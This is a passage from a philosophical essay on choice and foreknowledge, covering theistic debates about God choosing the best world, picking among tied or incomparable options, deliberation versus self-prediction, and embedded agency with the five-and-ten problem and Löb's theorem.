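The dispute matters less for other agents. Adams describes a God who doesn't always want the most valuable world, or who is content with one that is good enough. His argument gives no extra freedom to a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option it ranks highest. If a maximiser cares about grace, it will rank the worlds differently but still take the top one.

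### When there isn't a single best option

Both sides have so far assumed that one world is better than all the others. But several worlds may tie for best, several may be impossible to compare, or every world may have a better one above it. The same possibilities arise for any choice, which raises the question of what a maximiser with perfect conditional prediction would do in each case.

With a single best option the answer is easy. Offered plans worth 10, 9 and 7, it takes the 10.

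If the plans are worth 10, 10 and 7, it rejects the 7 but has no preference between the other two. Senor thinks ties are much more likely than a unique best world. If a world combines every kind of value in the best possible way, the same world with one extra blade of grass that makes no difference to its value is equally good, so there are two best worlds.

Incomparable options are harder to describe with numbers because no single number captures how good they are. Suppose that beauty and kindness both matter, but there is no correct rate at which to trade one for the other:

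| World | Beauty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 10 |
| Z | 3 | 3 |

Z is ruled out because X and Y are both better than it on both counts. X and Y remain, but they aren't tied. If they were, raising X's beauty to 10.1 would make it better than Y, and it seems odd that such a small improvement could do that. The philosopher William Mann gives the example of Teresa, who must choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and a successful career in opera. Neither life is better than the other, and one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* wouldn't make the operatic life the better one.

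The choice set, as defined for the levee, is empty here because neither X nor Y is at least as good as the other. The natural fix is to let the agent choose any option that no other option beats, which leaves X and Y.

In the last case, no option is best. Suppose there is a plan for every positive whole number *n*, and plan *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*. The plans are worth 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and so on, getting closer to 1 but never reaching it. Whichever plan the agent considers, the next one is better, so its choice set is empty even though its option set is infinite. If the agent refuses to act until it has found the best plan, it will never act.

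A sensible agent would settle for a plan that is good enough. If it takes plan 1,000, it gives up less than 0.001 compared with any other plan, which hardly matters. But if plan *n* were worth *n*, the values would grow without limit, and whatever plan the agent took, others would be better by any amount you like.

Rowe thinks there cannot be a perfect God if there is no best world. His principle is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. Without a best world, this applies to every creator. Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder tried to refute the principle with a story. Jove numbers the good worlds from the least good upwards and uses a randomising machine to choose which to create. It selects number 777. Juno does the same, and her machine selects number 999. Juno's world is better, but only because she was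 luckier, so she and Jove seem morally equal.

Rowe accepts that verdict but adds a version of a third creator, Thor, who refuses to consider any world up to number 800 and whose machine selects world 888. Thor seems better than the other two because he has higher standards. There could always be a creator with even higher standards, so no creator is perfect.

Jove can't escape this by claiming that he left everything to chance. No machine can be equally likely to pick each of infinitely many worlds, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Any machine he builds will almost never pick a world above some number, so he sets a standard by building it.

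Senor replies that Rowe's principle is plausible when there is a best world, because a creator who passed it over would lack the will to do his best. When there isn't one, "doing one's best" doesn't describe anything a creator could do, so failing to do it shows no fault. This seems right, at least about blame. Whether or not Senor is right, an agent with no best world to choose still has many paths open to it, and its rule for choosing doesn't select any of them.

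### Picking and choosing

A tie raises the question of how an agent can choose between two options when it has no reason to prefer one. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to one first.

Leibniz thought that God could never face a choice between equally good options. He argued that anyone who has a sufficient reason to act also has a sufficient reason to act in one particular way, since nobody can act "in general". He concluded that God would never make two pieces of matter exactly alike, because he would have no reason to put the first here and the second there instead of the other way round. Clarke thought this was absurd. He argued that God might have excellent reasons to make many identical particles and put them somewhere, without having any reason to prefer one arrangement to the same arrangement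 with two particles swapped.

In their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. You choose an option when you take it because you prefer it, and you pick one when you take it despite having no preference between the options, as with identical tins of soup on a shelf. The donkey has a very good reason to eat, and it can do so by picking.

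A maximiser's goals allow it to pick between equally good options. McCarthy's rule for choosing between two actions does this by selecting *a2* whenever the two results are equally good. Leibniz could reply that this selection has a sufficient reason, namely the way McCarthy wrote the rule. When a person crosses a threshold with his left foot first, Leibniz similarly attributed it to an unconscious perception or passion. But such a cause isn't a reason to think *a2* better, and Clarke only needs to claim that an agent can act sensibly without such a reason.

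Senor compares picking to buying breakfast cereal in a shop that stocks only identical boxes of Cheerios. You could have bought a different box, but your freedom is "strictly superficial". He thinks choosing between two favourite cereals is different, because you might feel like one more than the other that day.

A choice between incomparable options is more substantial. Teresa has a reason to go to Calcutta and a reason to sing, and neither defeats the other. Several philosophers have suggested that God decides such cases by brute preference, or in a way that expresses his character. Senor adds that if God's nature required him to prefer kindness to beauty, he would necessarily choose Y, and the original problem would return. The same goes for any agent. If a fixed preference breaks every deadlock, we can add it to the agent's goals, and its choice set shrinks to one option.

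### What accuracy changes

None of these differences between rankings comes from the agent's foresight. A perfect predictor still faces a tie if the options are tied. But how accurately the agent predicts does affect what it can tell about the ranking, so the worry about foresight has some truth in it.

Suppose a planner estimates that three plans are worth 10, 9.5 and 7, but each estimate may be off by up to 1 in either direction. The first plan is then worth between 9 and 11, the second between 8.5 and 10.5, and the third between 6 and 8. The planner can rule out the third plan, but it can't be sure which of the other two is better. If better foresight made the estimates exact and the numbers stayed the same, it could rule out the second plan too, leaving one acceptable plan instead of two.

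If an uncertain planner's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and it maximises expected value, it will still take the plan with the higher estimate. So uncertainty leaves it a choice only if the planner ignores differences smaller than its margin of error, or if its measurements are too coarse to detect a difference between the plans.

Greater accuracy can also reveal ties. If two plans are each worth 10, an inaccurate planner might estimate them at 10.4 and 9.7 and think only the first is best, when an exact planner would find that they are equally good.

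Compare an exact planner with one that rounds every value to the nearest whole number, with halves going up:

| True values | Best plans for the rounding planner | Best plans for the exact planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| X, Y and Z, scored on beauty and kindness | 2 | 2 |
| 1 − 1/*n* for every *n* | infinitely many | none |

In the bottom row, the strangest case, the rounding planner values every plan from the second onwards at 1, so it can pick any of them. The exact planner sees that each plan is slightly worse than the next and finds no best one, so its choice set is empty. It still has just as many plans available as the rounding planner.

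So foresight can narrow the options to a single plan if the plans differ in value and the planner couldn't previously detect the difference. It can't break real ties or determine how to weigh beauty against kindness.

### Why a perfect predictor wouldn't keep its options open

People often give something up to keep their options open. They rent before buying or put off signing a contract until they know more. Perfect foresight removes much of the reason to do this.

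A hypothetical company wants to build a factory to make video players. Two rival tape formats each have an even chance of becoming the standard. A factory for the winning format is worth 10, and a factory for the losing format is worth nothing. The company can build now, or it can wait a year until the winner is known and lose 1 in sales.

| | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No idea which format will win | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
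| Knows which format will win | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The company gains 4 by waiting if it has no foresight, but loses 1 by waiting if it does. Imperfect foresight can also change its decision. If its forecast is right with probability *p*, building now is worth 10*p*, so it should build now whenever *p* is above 0.9.

Economists have studied this as option value and preference for flexibility. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area irreversibly. They showed that if better information may arrive later, losing the option to decide then is a cost of building now. David Kreps gave a general account in 1979 by looking at how people rank menus. Someone who doesn't know what she will want tomorrow may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only one. Someone who knows she will want fish gains nothing from the steak, because a menu is worth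 only as much to her as the best thing on it.

A company with foresight can still build either factory when it decides. But if it knows which kind of player will win, it will commit at once, and a year later its factory can make only that kind, while a company that waited would still have both options. Agents with good foresight may therefore have fewer options later, because they no longer spend resources on keeping them open.

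There are exceptions. The well-informed company has no reason to hurry if waiting costs nothing. Kreps's diner is uncertain about her own tastes, and knowing about the world around her doesn't remove that uncertainty. An agent that could foresee the results of every action but, like the people in Buchanan's account, couldn't foresee what it would later care about would still have reason to keep its options open.

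### Is being moved by one's own goals a constraint?

Leibniz's defenders also reply to Rowe that even if God can only do the best, nothing outside him makes him do it. A prisoner is unfree because walls and chains stop him from doing what he wants, whereas God does exactly what he wants, for reasons he fully understands. On this view, acting only on one's own goals and reasons is self-government. Evan Fales, for instance, holds that God's freedom is perfect because no ignorance, bad reasoning or temptation interferes with his choice.

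Senor develops the reply by asking why anyone thinks that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. He traces the idea to three kinds of case, in which events before a person's birth settle what she does, someone manipulates her, or she suffers from a compulsion such as addiction. None of these applies to God. Nothing came before him, nobody manipulates him, and he acts because he sees what the reasons support. He lacks only the ability to act against what he has most reason to do, and Senor doubts that freedom could require being able to act irrationally.

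Wes Morriston objects with a story about a woman named Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence without any cause and whose nature prevents her from ever choosing anything except what reason and morality require. No earlier event determines what she does, and nobody is manipulating her. Morriston still thinks she clearly isn't free, because her nature, rather than she herself, is responsible for her good behaviour. Rowe makes the same point with a leaf in the wind. Even if the leaf were conscious, it would have no choice about moving, and Rowe thinks God has no more choice about doing what is best.

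The leaf is a poor comparison because desires and knowledge play no part in how it moves, whereas God would have created a different world if that one had been the best. Bonnie's case is harder to dismiss. Thomas Morris tried to answer this kind of objection by arguing that God causes his own nature and so is responsible for it. But God would apparently need a nature before he could cause anything, and even Morris accepts that God could not have caused a different one.

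The self-government reply is also weaker for any agent that isn't God. People get many of their goals from their genes and upbringing, and a designed mind would get its goals from its designers. Even if such agents act only on their own goals, those goals came from earlier events or other agents, so Senor's first two kinds of case could apply.

However, neither the reply nor the objection depends on how much the agent foresees. Bonnie's nature would make her do whatever seemed best to her even if she could see only a day ahead. Seeing the whole future would put no further pressure on her, though she would make fewer mistakes about what reason and morality require.

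## A being that already knows what it will do

If a being that foresees everything knows on Monday that it will raise the levee on Friday, many philosophers think it couldn't spend Tuesday deliberating about whether to do so. They hold, as Hunt (1992) puts it in *Omniprescient Agency*, that one cannot deliberate over what one already knows is going to happen.

This principle hardly restricts people. We rarely know in advance what we will do, and we don't deliberate about the things we do know in advance, such as tomorrow's sunrise. We can also forget what we know, and wonder where to eat when we have already accepted a dinner invitation. But a being that foresees everything and never forgets it would have nothing to deliberate about.

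Richard Taylor (not the Taylor who wrote with Dennett) defended the principle in 1964. *Two Problems with Knowing the Future* (Hunt 1997) quotes his argument that you can know what you are going to do only by inferring it or by deciding it. If you infer it from other facts, you are treating it as something that doesn't depend on your deliberation, and if you know it because you have decided, your deliberation is over.

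Believers in God could accept that God never deliberates. Descartes thought that an agent who always saw clearly what was true and good would never need to deliberate. People often decide things without deliberating, and God might do the same.

### Can it make decisions?

Richard La Croix argued in 1976 that it can't. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, reduces his argument to three steps:

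1. If God decides to do something, there is an earlier time at which he doesn't know whether he will decide to do it.
2. God knows about every event before it happens, and his decisions are events.
3. So God can't decide to do anything.

La Croix also concluded that such a being has no free will and acts only from necessity. He assumed that God exists in time and that future decisions can be known in advance.

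Philip Quinn replied in 1978 with two objections to the first step. In the first, Smith knows that he will decide to go to tomorrow's concert if White invites him, and he learns tonight that White will invite him in the morning. Smith then seems to know tonight what he will decide tomorrow. Quinn also suggested that God might have made all his decisions at the first moment of time, so there was no earlier moment when he could have been ignorant of them.

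Kapitan thinks Smith has already decided. People usually know they would accept an invitation because they already intend to accept it if it comes, so Smith makes up his mind as soon as he hears that White will invite him. In the morning he will only *rehearse* the decision, like someone who decides at night to go swimming at nine and wakes up still meaning to go.

That is a good answer about Smith, but another example is harder to explain away. A man hates winter sports, but his fiancée loves skiing and he knows that his tastes will come to resemble hers. So he knows he will decide to go skiing next winter, although he has no wish to go now. Kapitan asks whether the man really knows this, and whether he might already intend to go to please her. We can remove both doubts by supposing that the same thing happened to all five of his brothers, and that he is dismayed to think it will happen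 to him.

Kapitan isn't sure that ignorance must come before every decision, so he gives a different argument about God. To decide is to choose one action from several that you regard as open to you. To regard an action as open, he argues, you must believe that nothing you know settles whether you will do it. God knows everything he will do, so none of his actions can seem open to him, and he can't decide on any of them. The argument also rules out the suggestion about the first moment of time. To decide at that moment, God would have to believe that he had not yet decided, and since all his beliefs are true, he would not have.

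Quinn also replied that God could have intentions even if he couldn't make decisions. God might have had his intentions from eternity, and they could have been different. In a 1991 paper, Kapitan argued that an all-knowing being can't have intentions either. He claimed that an agent has to acquire an intention at some time, and can do so only if it regards the action as open.

### Intending without ever having decided

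Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, replies that Kapitan has confused intending with deciding. If you decided two hours ago to phone your mother this evening, you still intend to phone her, even though you are no longer deciding whether to. A being whose mind had always been made up could therefore have intentions without ever having formed them.

According to Hunt, an action is intentional because it depends on the agent's beliefs and goals. If you take an umbrella because it is raining and you want to stay dry, you take it intentionally. If you take it because a hypnotist gave you an urge to pick up umbrellas, the action isn't intentional, even though you acquired that urge at a definite time. Hunt borrows the philosopher William Alston's idea that God's intentions could depend on God's beliefs and goals without coming after them, just as one quantity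 in a physical system can depend on the value of another at the same instant.

This seems right, and it means that an agent could act for reasons without ever making up its mind. If another of its plans had been better than the one it follows, it would have intended that one instead.

Hunt also rejects the idea that it is pointless to intend something you know will happen. He compares it to an argument people are said to have made during the bombing of London in 1940. The argument was that there was no reason to take precautions, because they wouldn't help if a bomb was going to kill you and you didn't need them if one wasn't. But your precautions may be the reason no bomb kills you. Similarly, the crews may raise the levee on Friday only because the planner intends them to.

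Kapitan's main argument depends on what an agent must believe to regard an action as open. He gives the example of Nathan, who has ruled out drinking whiskey for deep moral reasons and no longer considers it an open alternative. Hunt compares Nathan to a man whose phobia stops him from touching umbrellas. That man believes he *can't* pick up the umbrella, whereas Nathan believes only that he *won't* drink the whiskey, and he could reconsider.

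Kapitan counts an action as open only if nothing the agent believes settles whether it will occur. If an agent believes it will raise the levee on Friday, that belief settles the matter, because every statement follows from itself. Hunt thinks the agent should consider only its beliefs about the past. The agent can't change the past, so if the past settles what it will do, it may reasonably conclude that it has no alternative. Its belief about Friday doesn't justify that conclusion, since the belief may be true only because of what the agent later chooses.

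Hunt uses a story by Alvin Goldman to show that you can believe you will do something without intending to do it. A man finds a book of predictions about his life. They keep coming true, and he comes to trust the book completely. Then he reads on the last page that he will kill himself in five years. He believes this, but his life is going well and he has no intention of doing it. He will form the intention only when his circumstances change for the worse.

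### The problem of agency and the problem of freedom

Hunt later distinguished two problems that foreknowledge is supposed to create. The *problem of agency* is that believing you will do something seems to stop you from deciding or intending to do it. The *problem of freedom* is that if an infallible being already believes you will do something, you seem unable to do anything else.

The problem of agency affects only someone who already has a belief about what they will do. The belief doesn't have to be true, so someone who believes a fraudulent fortune-teller would have the problem too. The problem of freedom arises only if the being is infallible, but it affects everyone whose actions the being foresees.

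Philosophers had treated these problems as independent, but Hunt argues that the problem of agency depends on the problem of freedom. Suppose you believe that you will raise the levee. According to the argument, you then infer that you have no alternative, and so you see no point in deliberating. Hunt accepts that a rational agent who thought it had no alternative wouldn't deliberate. He asks why it would think so, and considers three arguments that might persuade it:

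- **Necessarily, if I am going to raise the levee, then I am going to raise it. So I necessarily will.** This is a fallacy. The "if … then" statement is necessary, but it doesn't follow that raising the levee is.
- **It was already true before I was born that I would raise the levee, and I can't change the past.** But this truth is only superficially about the past. "I drank schnapps on 1 May" is settled once the day is over. "I drank schnapps on 1 May for the last time" depends on what I drink afterwards. The old truth about the levee also depends on what I do later.
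- **God believed before I was born that I would raise the levee, and God can't be wrong.** A past belief seems to be as fixed as any other past event, and this one guarantees that I will raise the levee. Philosophers still disagree about whether this argument works.

Only the third argument could give a rational agent a reason to think that it has no alternative, and it requires an infallible foreknower. When Kapitan revised his argument in 1994, he appealed to what God had known in the past about God's own future actions. Hunt thinks this improved the argument but made it depend on the unresolved dispute about the third argument.

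If that argument is sound, it is worse for God than for us, because he would know that it is sound and that he has no alternative to anything he does. If it is unsound, he can foresee all his actions without mistakenly inferring that he must perform them.

A superintelligence that is part of the physical world would be fallible. Once it has predicted that it will raise the levee, it can't change the fact that it made the prediction. But the prediction could be wrong, so it doesn't follow that the superintelligence must raise the levee.

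### When the reasons run out

Perhaps a perfect foreknower doesn't need to deliberate when one option is clearly best. Teresa's choice between Calcutta and the opera seems different, because her reasons don't settle it. In *Omniprescience and serious deliberation*, Coffman examines an argument about choices like hers. He defines *serious deliberation* as trying to choose between incompatible actions when you know that your reasons don't conclusively favour any of them. According to the argument, a being can't do this if it always has every truth about the future consciously in mind and is completely confident of each one.

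Coffman thinks this is the most promising argument of its kind and that it should worry many traditional theists. But he rejects it because he thinks it depends on the disputed claim that such complete foreknowledge is incompatible with freedom.

A planner that always takes the best plan can predict its choice by working out which plan is best. Teresa can't predict hers this way, because her reasons are compatible with either life. She would need some other source of foreknowledge, such as a book like Goldman's or direct sight of the future.

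### Knowing because you have decided

Taylor thought that once you know what you will do, you can no longer deliberate about it, whether you inferred it or decided it. But if you know because you decided, that knowledge can't have prevented the decision. Hunt gives the example of a teacher who has decided to fail a student but hasn't yet done so. The teacher believes that he will fail the student, that he will do so only if he decides to, and that it is still within his power not to. If he starts deliberating again, he no longer knows what he will do.

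Now suppose he had read in a book like Goldman's that he was going to fail the student. He might be just as certain that he would do it, but he would not yet have decided to, and he would still have to mark the essay.

Self-prediction by calculation falls between these cases. A planner knows that it always takes the best plan. It works out that raising the levee is best and infers that it will raise the levee. By Taylor's classification, it can't deliberate because it has inferred what it will do. But it had to compare the plans to draw this inference, and deliberating would have involved the same comparison. An agent can skip the comparison only if its prediction comes from another source, such as a record of past behaviour or the word of a trusted adviser.

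According to the argument about self-knowledge in the opening section, an agent that knows what it will do has nothing left to decide. That is true if the agent knows because it has already decided, but the teacher who knows only from reading the book still has a decision to make.

### A probability instead of certainty

Real agents are rarely certain about what they will do. A diner who is still choosing between red and white wine might think that he will probably order the white. According to the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, he should not have even this opinion while he is deliberating. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes two claims:

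- **The weak thesis:** while you are choosing among some options, you must regard each of them as a serious possibility. You can't be certain that you will take one of them or that you won't.
- **The strong thesis:** while you are choosing, you should not assign any probability at all to your taking a particular option.

The strong thesis covers only the agent's own current choice. A waiter can think it 70 per cent likely that the diner will order white wine, and so could the diner himself that morning, before he began to think about it. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek quotes Spohn as saying that probably anyone will find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Hájek disagrees, and he spends the rest of the paper arguing against the strong thesis.

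### What the diner will pay for a ticket

A common way to measure people's credences is to ask what they would pay for a bet. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Levi and Spohn argue that this method fails when the bet is on your own choice.

Suppose white wine is worth 5 to the diner and red is worth 4. Before he orders, someone offers him a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if he orders red.

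| | Order white | Order red |
|---|---|---|
| Without the ticket | 5 | 4 |
| With the ticket | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 |

He should buy the ticket at any price below 2 and order red, because red with the ticket is then worth more than the 5 he gets from white without it. So he would pay up to two thirds of the prize, and by the usual method his credence that he will order red is about 0.67. But he would have paid just as much if, before the offer, he had been almost certain that he would order white.

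The figure also changes with the size of the prize:

| Prize if he orders red | Highest price he would pay | Supposed credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

The most he would pay for a ticket is always 1 less than the prize, whatever the odds, because he loses 1 by drinking red instead of white. He would refuse a ticket that costs 0.10 and pays 1, even at odds of nine to one, because the gain of 0.90 is less than the 1 he loses on the wine. He would buy a ticket that costs 10 and pays 12, despite the poor odds, because the gain of 2 more than covers that loss.

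If someone instead offered him a ticket that paid 3 if he ordered white, he would pay anything up to 3, since he prefers white anyway. His supposed credence in white is therefore 1. Adding his supposed credence of 0.67 in red gives 1.67, but the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1. The prices he would pay reflect his preferences between the wines, not his beliefs about what he will order.

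Levi builds a further argument on the ticket for white. If the price measured the diner's credence, he would be certain he was going to order white. By the weak thesis, red would then no longer be one of his options. The same would happen in every choice, so an agent's option set would always shrink to its choice set, leaving the rules for choosing well with nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this by denying that the diner should assign probabilities to his options while he is choosing. The diner could have such probabilities without inconsistency, but he couldn't use them to work out what his options are worth, so Levi thinks they are useless.

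### Is the price the right measure?

*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) concludes that it need not. One of Rabinowicz's objections, which Levi quotes, is that the price in the argument is for the ticket and the red wine together. Suppose the diner buys the ticket for 1 but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that he will then order red. He can expect 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 on average, less than the 5 he would get by ignoring the offer and ordering white. So if he doubts that he will order red, he may turn the ticket down.

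Levi answers that this diner isn't in control of what he orders. "Buy the ticket and order red" is one of the four options in the table, and choosing an option means you will carry it out. If the diner can't rely on himself to order red, he is only choosing whether to buy a ticket. His price for the ticket will reflect his beliefs, but he isn't deliberating about the wine.

Rabinowicz also asks what happens if the wines are equally good. The diner would then seem willing to pay as much as the prize for a ticket on either wine, although he can't be certain that he will order both. Levi agrees that he can't, and says that the diner's preferences then determine the price only of a ticket that pays out whichever wine he orders.

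Levi's answers defend the claim that the diner's price doesn't reveal a credence, but it doesn't follow that the diner has none. If a thermometer heats the water, its reading won't give the water's original temperature, but the water still had one. Hájek makes this point with a bet on sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. Betting prices are a poor measure of belief whenever the bet affects the event being bet on.

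Hájek also denies that red stops being an option, because a diner who is certain he will order the white is still *able* to order the red. Levi's conclusion follows only if an "available" option means one that the diner thinks he might take. In the terms used for the levee, the diner's certainty doesn't shrink his option set.

### Do these probabilities do any work?

Spohn also argued that a decision-maker simply doesn't need probabilities for his own actions. White is worth 5 and red is worth 4 whether the diner thinks he is 10 or 90 per cent likely to order white. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends such probabilities, agrees that they "wash out" of the calculation. In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes, he says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". But he sees no need to ban the probabilities in order to avoid the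 fallacy. (An exception is someone who enjoys defying predictions about himself, since for him a prediction changes what the action is worth.)

Hájek replies to Spohn that credences can exist without helping us decide. He thinks they mainly serve to represent uncertainty, and someone deliberating is uncertain about what he will do. He also points to theories in which they do help. Brian Skyrms describes deliberation as a process in which an agent keeps revising the probabilities of its own actions. Suppose the diner starts at 50 per cent for each wine. His indecision is then worth 4.5 on average. White is worth more than that, so he raises its probability, say to 70 per cent, which raises the average to 4.7. White is still worth more, so he keeps raising its probability until he is practically certain to order it.

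Levi thinks his thesis counts against Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to an agent's own acts as it does to everything else. He thinks it also counts against game theorists who assume that all players know the probability of every move, including their own.

Hájek thinks the strong thesis has strange consequences of its own. The diner's credence would vanish when he opened the menu and reappear when he closed it, although he had learned nothing that would justify either change. He also couldn't judge that he was more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. The thesis would also rule out some credences about things other than one's own choices. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't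 have one that his wife will worry.

Levi claims that an agent with credences about its own choice must be certain that it will choose rationally. Hájek doubts this, since a rational agent can admit that it might make a mistake. Even an agent that was certain might not yet know which option was rational, and it could deliberate to find out. Levi might respond that he has in mind an ideal agent that sees this immediately. Hájek says that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, so the thesis should be that "rationality crowds out deliberation". This version applies more directly to a superintelligence than Levi's does. A superintelligence that could compare all its plans instantly would have no period of indecision in which to predict itself, but it would still select a plan because of how the plans compared.

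### Marathons and lotteries

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but thinks he overlooks the most plausible version of his opponents' view, which she takes from Berislav Marušić. Choosing a wine is too easy a case to show the problem, because once you have decided on red, you will almost certainly order it.

She considers someone who is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only about 30 per cent of their past exercise resolutions. If the would-be runner believes they will keep this one, they are ignoring the evidence. If they believe they probably won't, it is hard to see how they could sincerely resolve to do it. But if people never resolved to do anything they might well fail at, they could hardly marry or give up smoking.

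Suppose instead that the woman trains reliably, but the race has a lottery for places and she has a 30 per cent chance of winning one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in either case. Vavova thinks the woman herself should regard the two cases differently, because it is up to her whether she sticks to her training but not whether she wins the lottery. Treating her training as a matter of luck would be a mistake and might cause her to fail.

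Hájek objects to arguments of this kind, arguing that other people can predict what we do without denying that we are free. Vavova replies that the bookmaker does ignore the woman's agency, but that this does no harm because the bookmaker isn't trying to decide what to do.

Vavova thinks deliberation complicates prediction, but she doesn't conclude that the woman should have no credence. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can look for support and avoid making the attempt during a stressful month. The failure rate therefore matters to her deliberation, but not in the way it matters to a bookmaker. Vavova admits she hasn't worked out exactly how it matters. She suggests the woman might be more confident of success than the statistics alone would justify, or might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

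The woman may not need either suggestion if she uses her record to predict what would happen under each choice. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of finishing the training if she trains alone and a 60 per cent chance if she joins a club. She can believe both figures and join the club, without distorting her evidence or treating her success as a matter of luck. But part of the puzzle remains. If she had only a 40 per cent chance even with the club, she would still have to resolve to do something she thought she probably wouldn't do.

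### An agent that is usually right about itself

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price propose that the thesis has a valid core, and they attribute some of the apparent disagreements to terminology. According to Hájek, Price has also suggested that a deliberating agent may have credences about its own choice, but that they are "muted", meaning they don't guide the choice. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from the strong thesis, though he wonders what a credence is if it doesn't play its usual role.

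A hypothetical planner has predicted its own decisions correctly 19 times out of 20. It is still deciding whether to build the levee or move the houses, and it thinks it is 95 per cent likely to choose the levee. A supplier asks whether to set aside clay, which the town will need only for the levee.

Levi and Spohn hold that the planner should assign no probability to its choice until it has finished deliberating, so it couldn't tell the supplier how likely it is to need the clay. Rabinowicz and Hájek would let it say "95 per cent" and go on comparing the plans. Price's suggestion has the same practical result, as long as the planner doesn't treat the 95 per cent as a reason to choose the levee. Levi and Spohn's view is the hardest to accept, because the supplier's question is sensible and the planner has good evidence about the answer.

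Vavova's distinction matters most after the planner has chosen the levee. Suppose it then finds that it has carried out only 80 per cent of its past decisions. If floods and strikes stopped the rest, it should treat the 20 per cent failure rate as it treats the weather. If it abandoned them itself when the work became difficult, the figure shows where it needs to prepare, perhaps by signing contracts that penalise it for stopping.

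## Programs that predict their own next action

A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, so it can try to predict its next action by reading that code. Problems arise when the action depends on the prediction. In one small example, a program that reasons correctly about itself takes five dollars when it could have taken ten.

### Inside and outside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He may have a model of the whole game in his head, but he never has to think about himself because he is outside the game. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change, so her own choice of action is a fact about that environment. She is an embedded agent, an agent that is part of the world it models.

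The levee planner is in Emmy's position if its computers are in the basement of the town hall. A plan that floods the basement switches off the planner. The success of today's plan depends on what the planner decides next month, and the clay supplier acts on what he expects it to decide. An accurate model of the town therefore has to include the planner.

The standard theoretical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, is in Alexei's position. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It considers every program that might be turning its actions into percepts, and gives each *n*-bit program a weight of 2^−*n*. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about one millionth, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, and chooses the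 action with the highest expected total reward according to the programs that remain.

Actions enter these programs from outside, like presses on a game controller. AIXI computes what each program would return after each possible action, but it never predicts which action it will take. It couldn't be one of the programs anyway, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that AIXI has a further protection, because nothing in the environment in its framework can make the reward depend on how likely AIXI thought its own decision was. Emmy has no such protection, since someone else in her world could study her and act on what they find.

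### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant use a very easy decision to show what can go wrong for an embedded agent. A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill are on the table, and the agent wants as much money as possible. The world is a program with two lines:

1. If *Agent* = 10, pay 10.
2. If *Agent* = 5, pay 5.

The agent is a program with three lines. It has the source code of both programs.

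1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if *Agent* = 5 then *World* = *x*, and if *Agent* = 10 then *World* = *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

Line 1 is the program's version of conditional prediction. Line 2 takes the smaller bill only if the program has proved that doing so pays more. One would expect the search to find the proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 10. That proof doesn't trigger line 2, so line 3 would output 10.

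But in the program's logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "If 7 is an even number, this bill is worth a million dollars" counts as true. So if the program could prove that it takes the 5, it could also prove "if *Agent* = 10 then *World* = 0", because the first part would be false. It would then have a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, and line 2 would make it take the 5.

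This looks harmless, because the program has no obvious way to prove that it takes the 5 before it has done so. Call the dangerous sentence *G*: "if *Agent* = 5 then *World* = 5, and if *Agent* = 10 then *World* = 0". The program can reason about *G* as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of *G*.
2. Then the search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, line 2 outputs 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of *G* is true.
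4. The program doesn't output 10, so the second half of *G* is true as well.
5. So if there is a proof of *G*, then *G* is true.

Nothing here shows that there *is* a proof of *G*. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 supplies the missing step.

### Löb's theorem

We might expect a reliable system of proof to be able to vouch for itself, by proving "if I can prove this sentence, then it is true" about any sentence at all. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only for sentences that it can already prove. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that":

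□(□*G* → *G*) → □*G*

For example, if the system could prove "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *H* be the sentence "if *H* is provable, then *G* is true", and suppose we have already proved "if *G* is provable, then *G* is true".

1. Suppose *H* is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *H* is provable. Putting this together with *H*, it can prove *G*.
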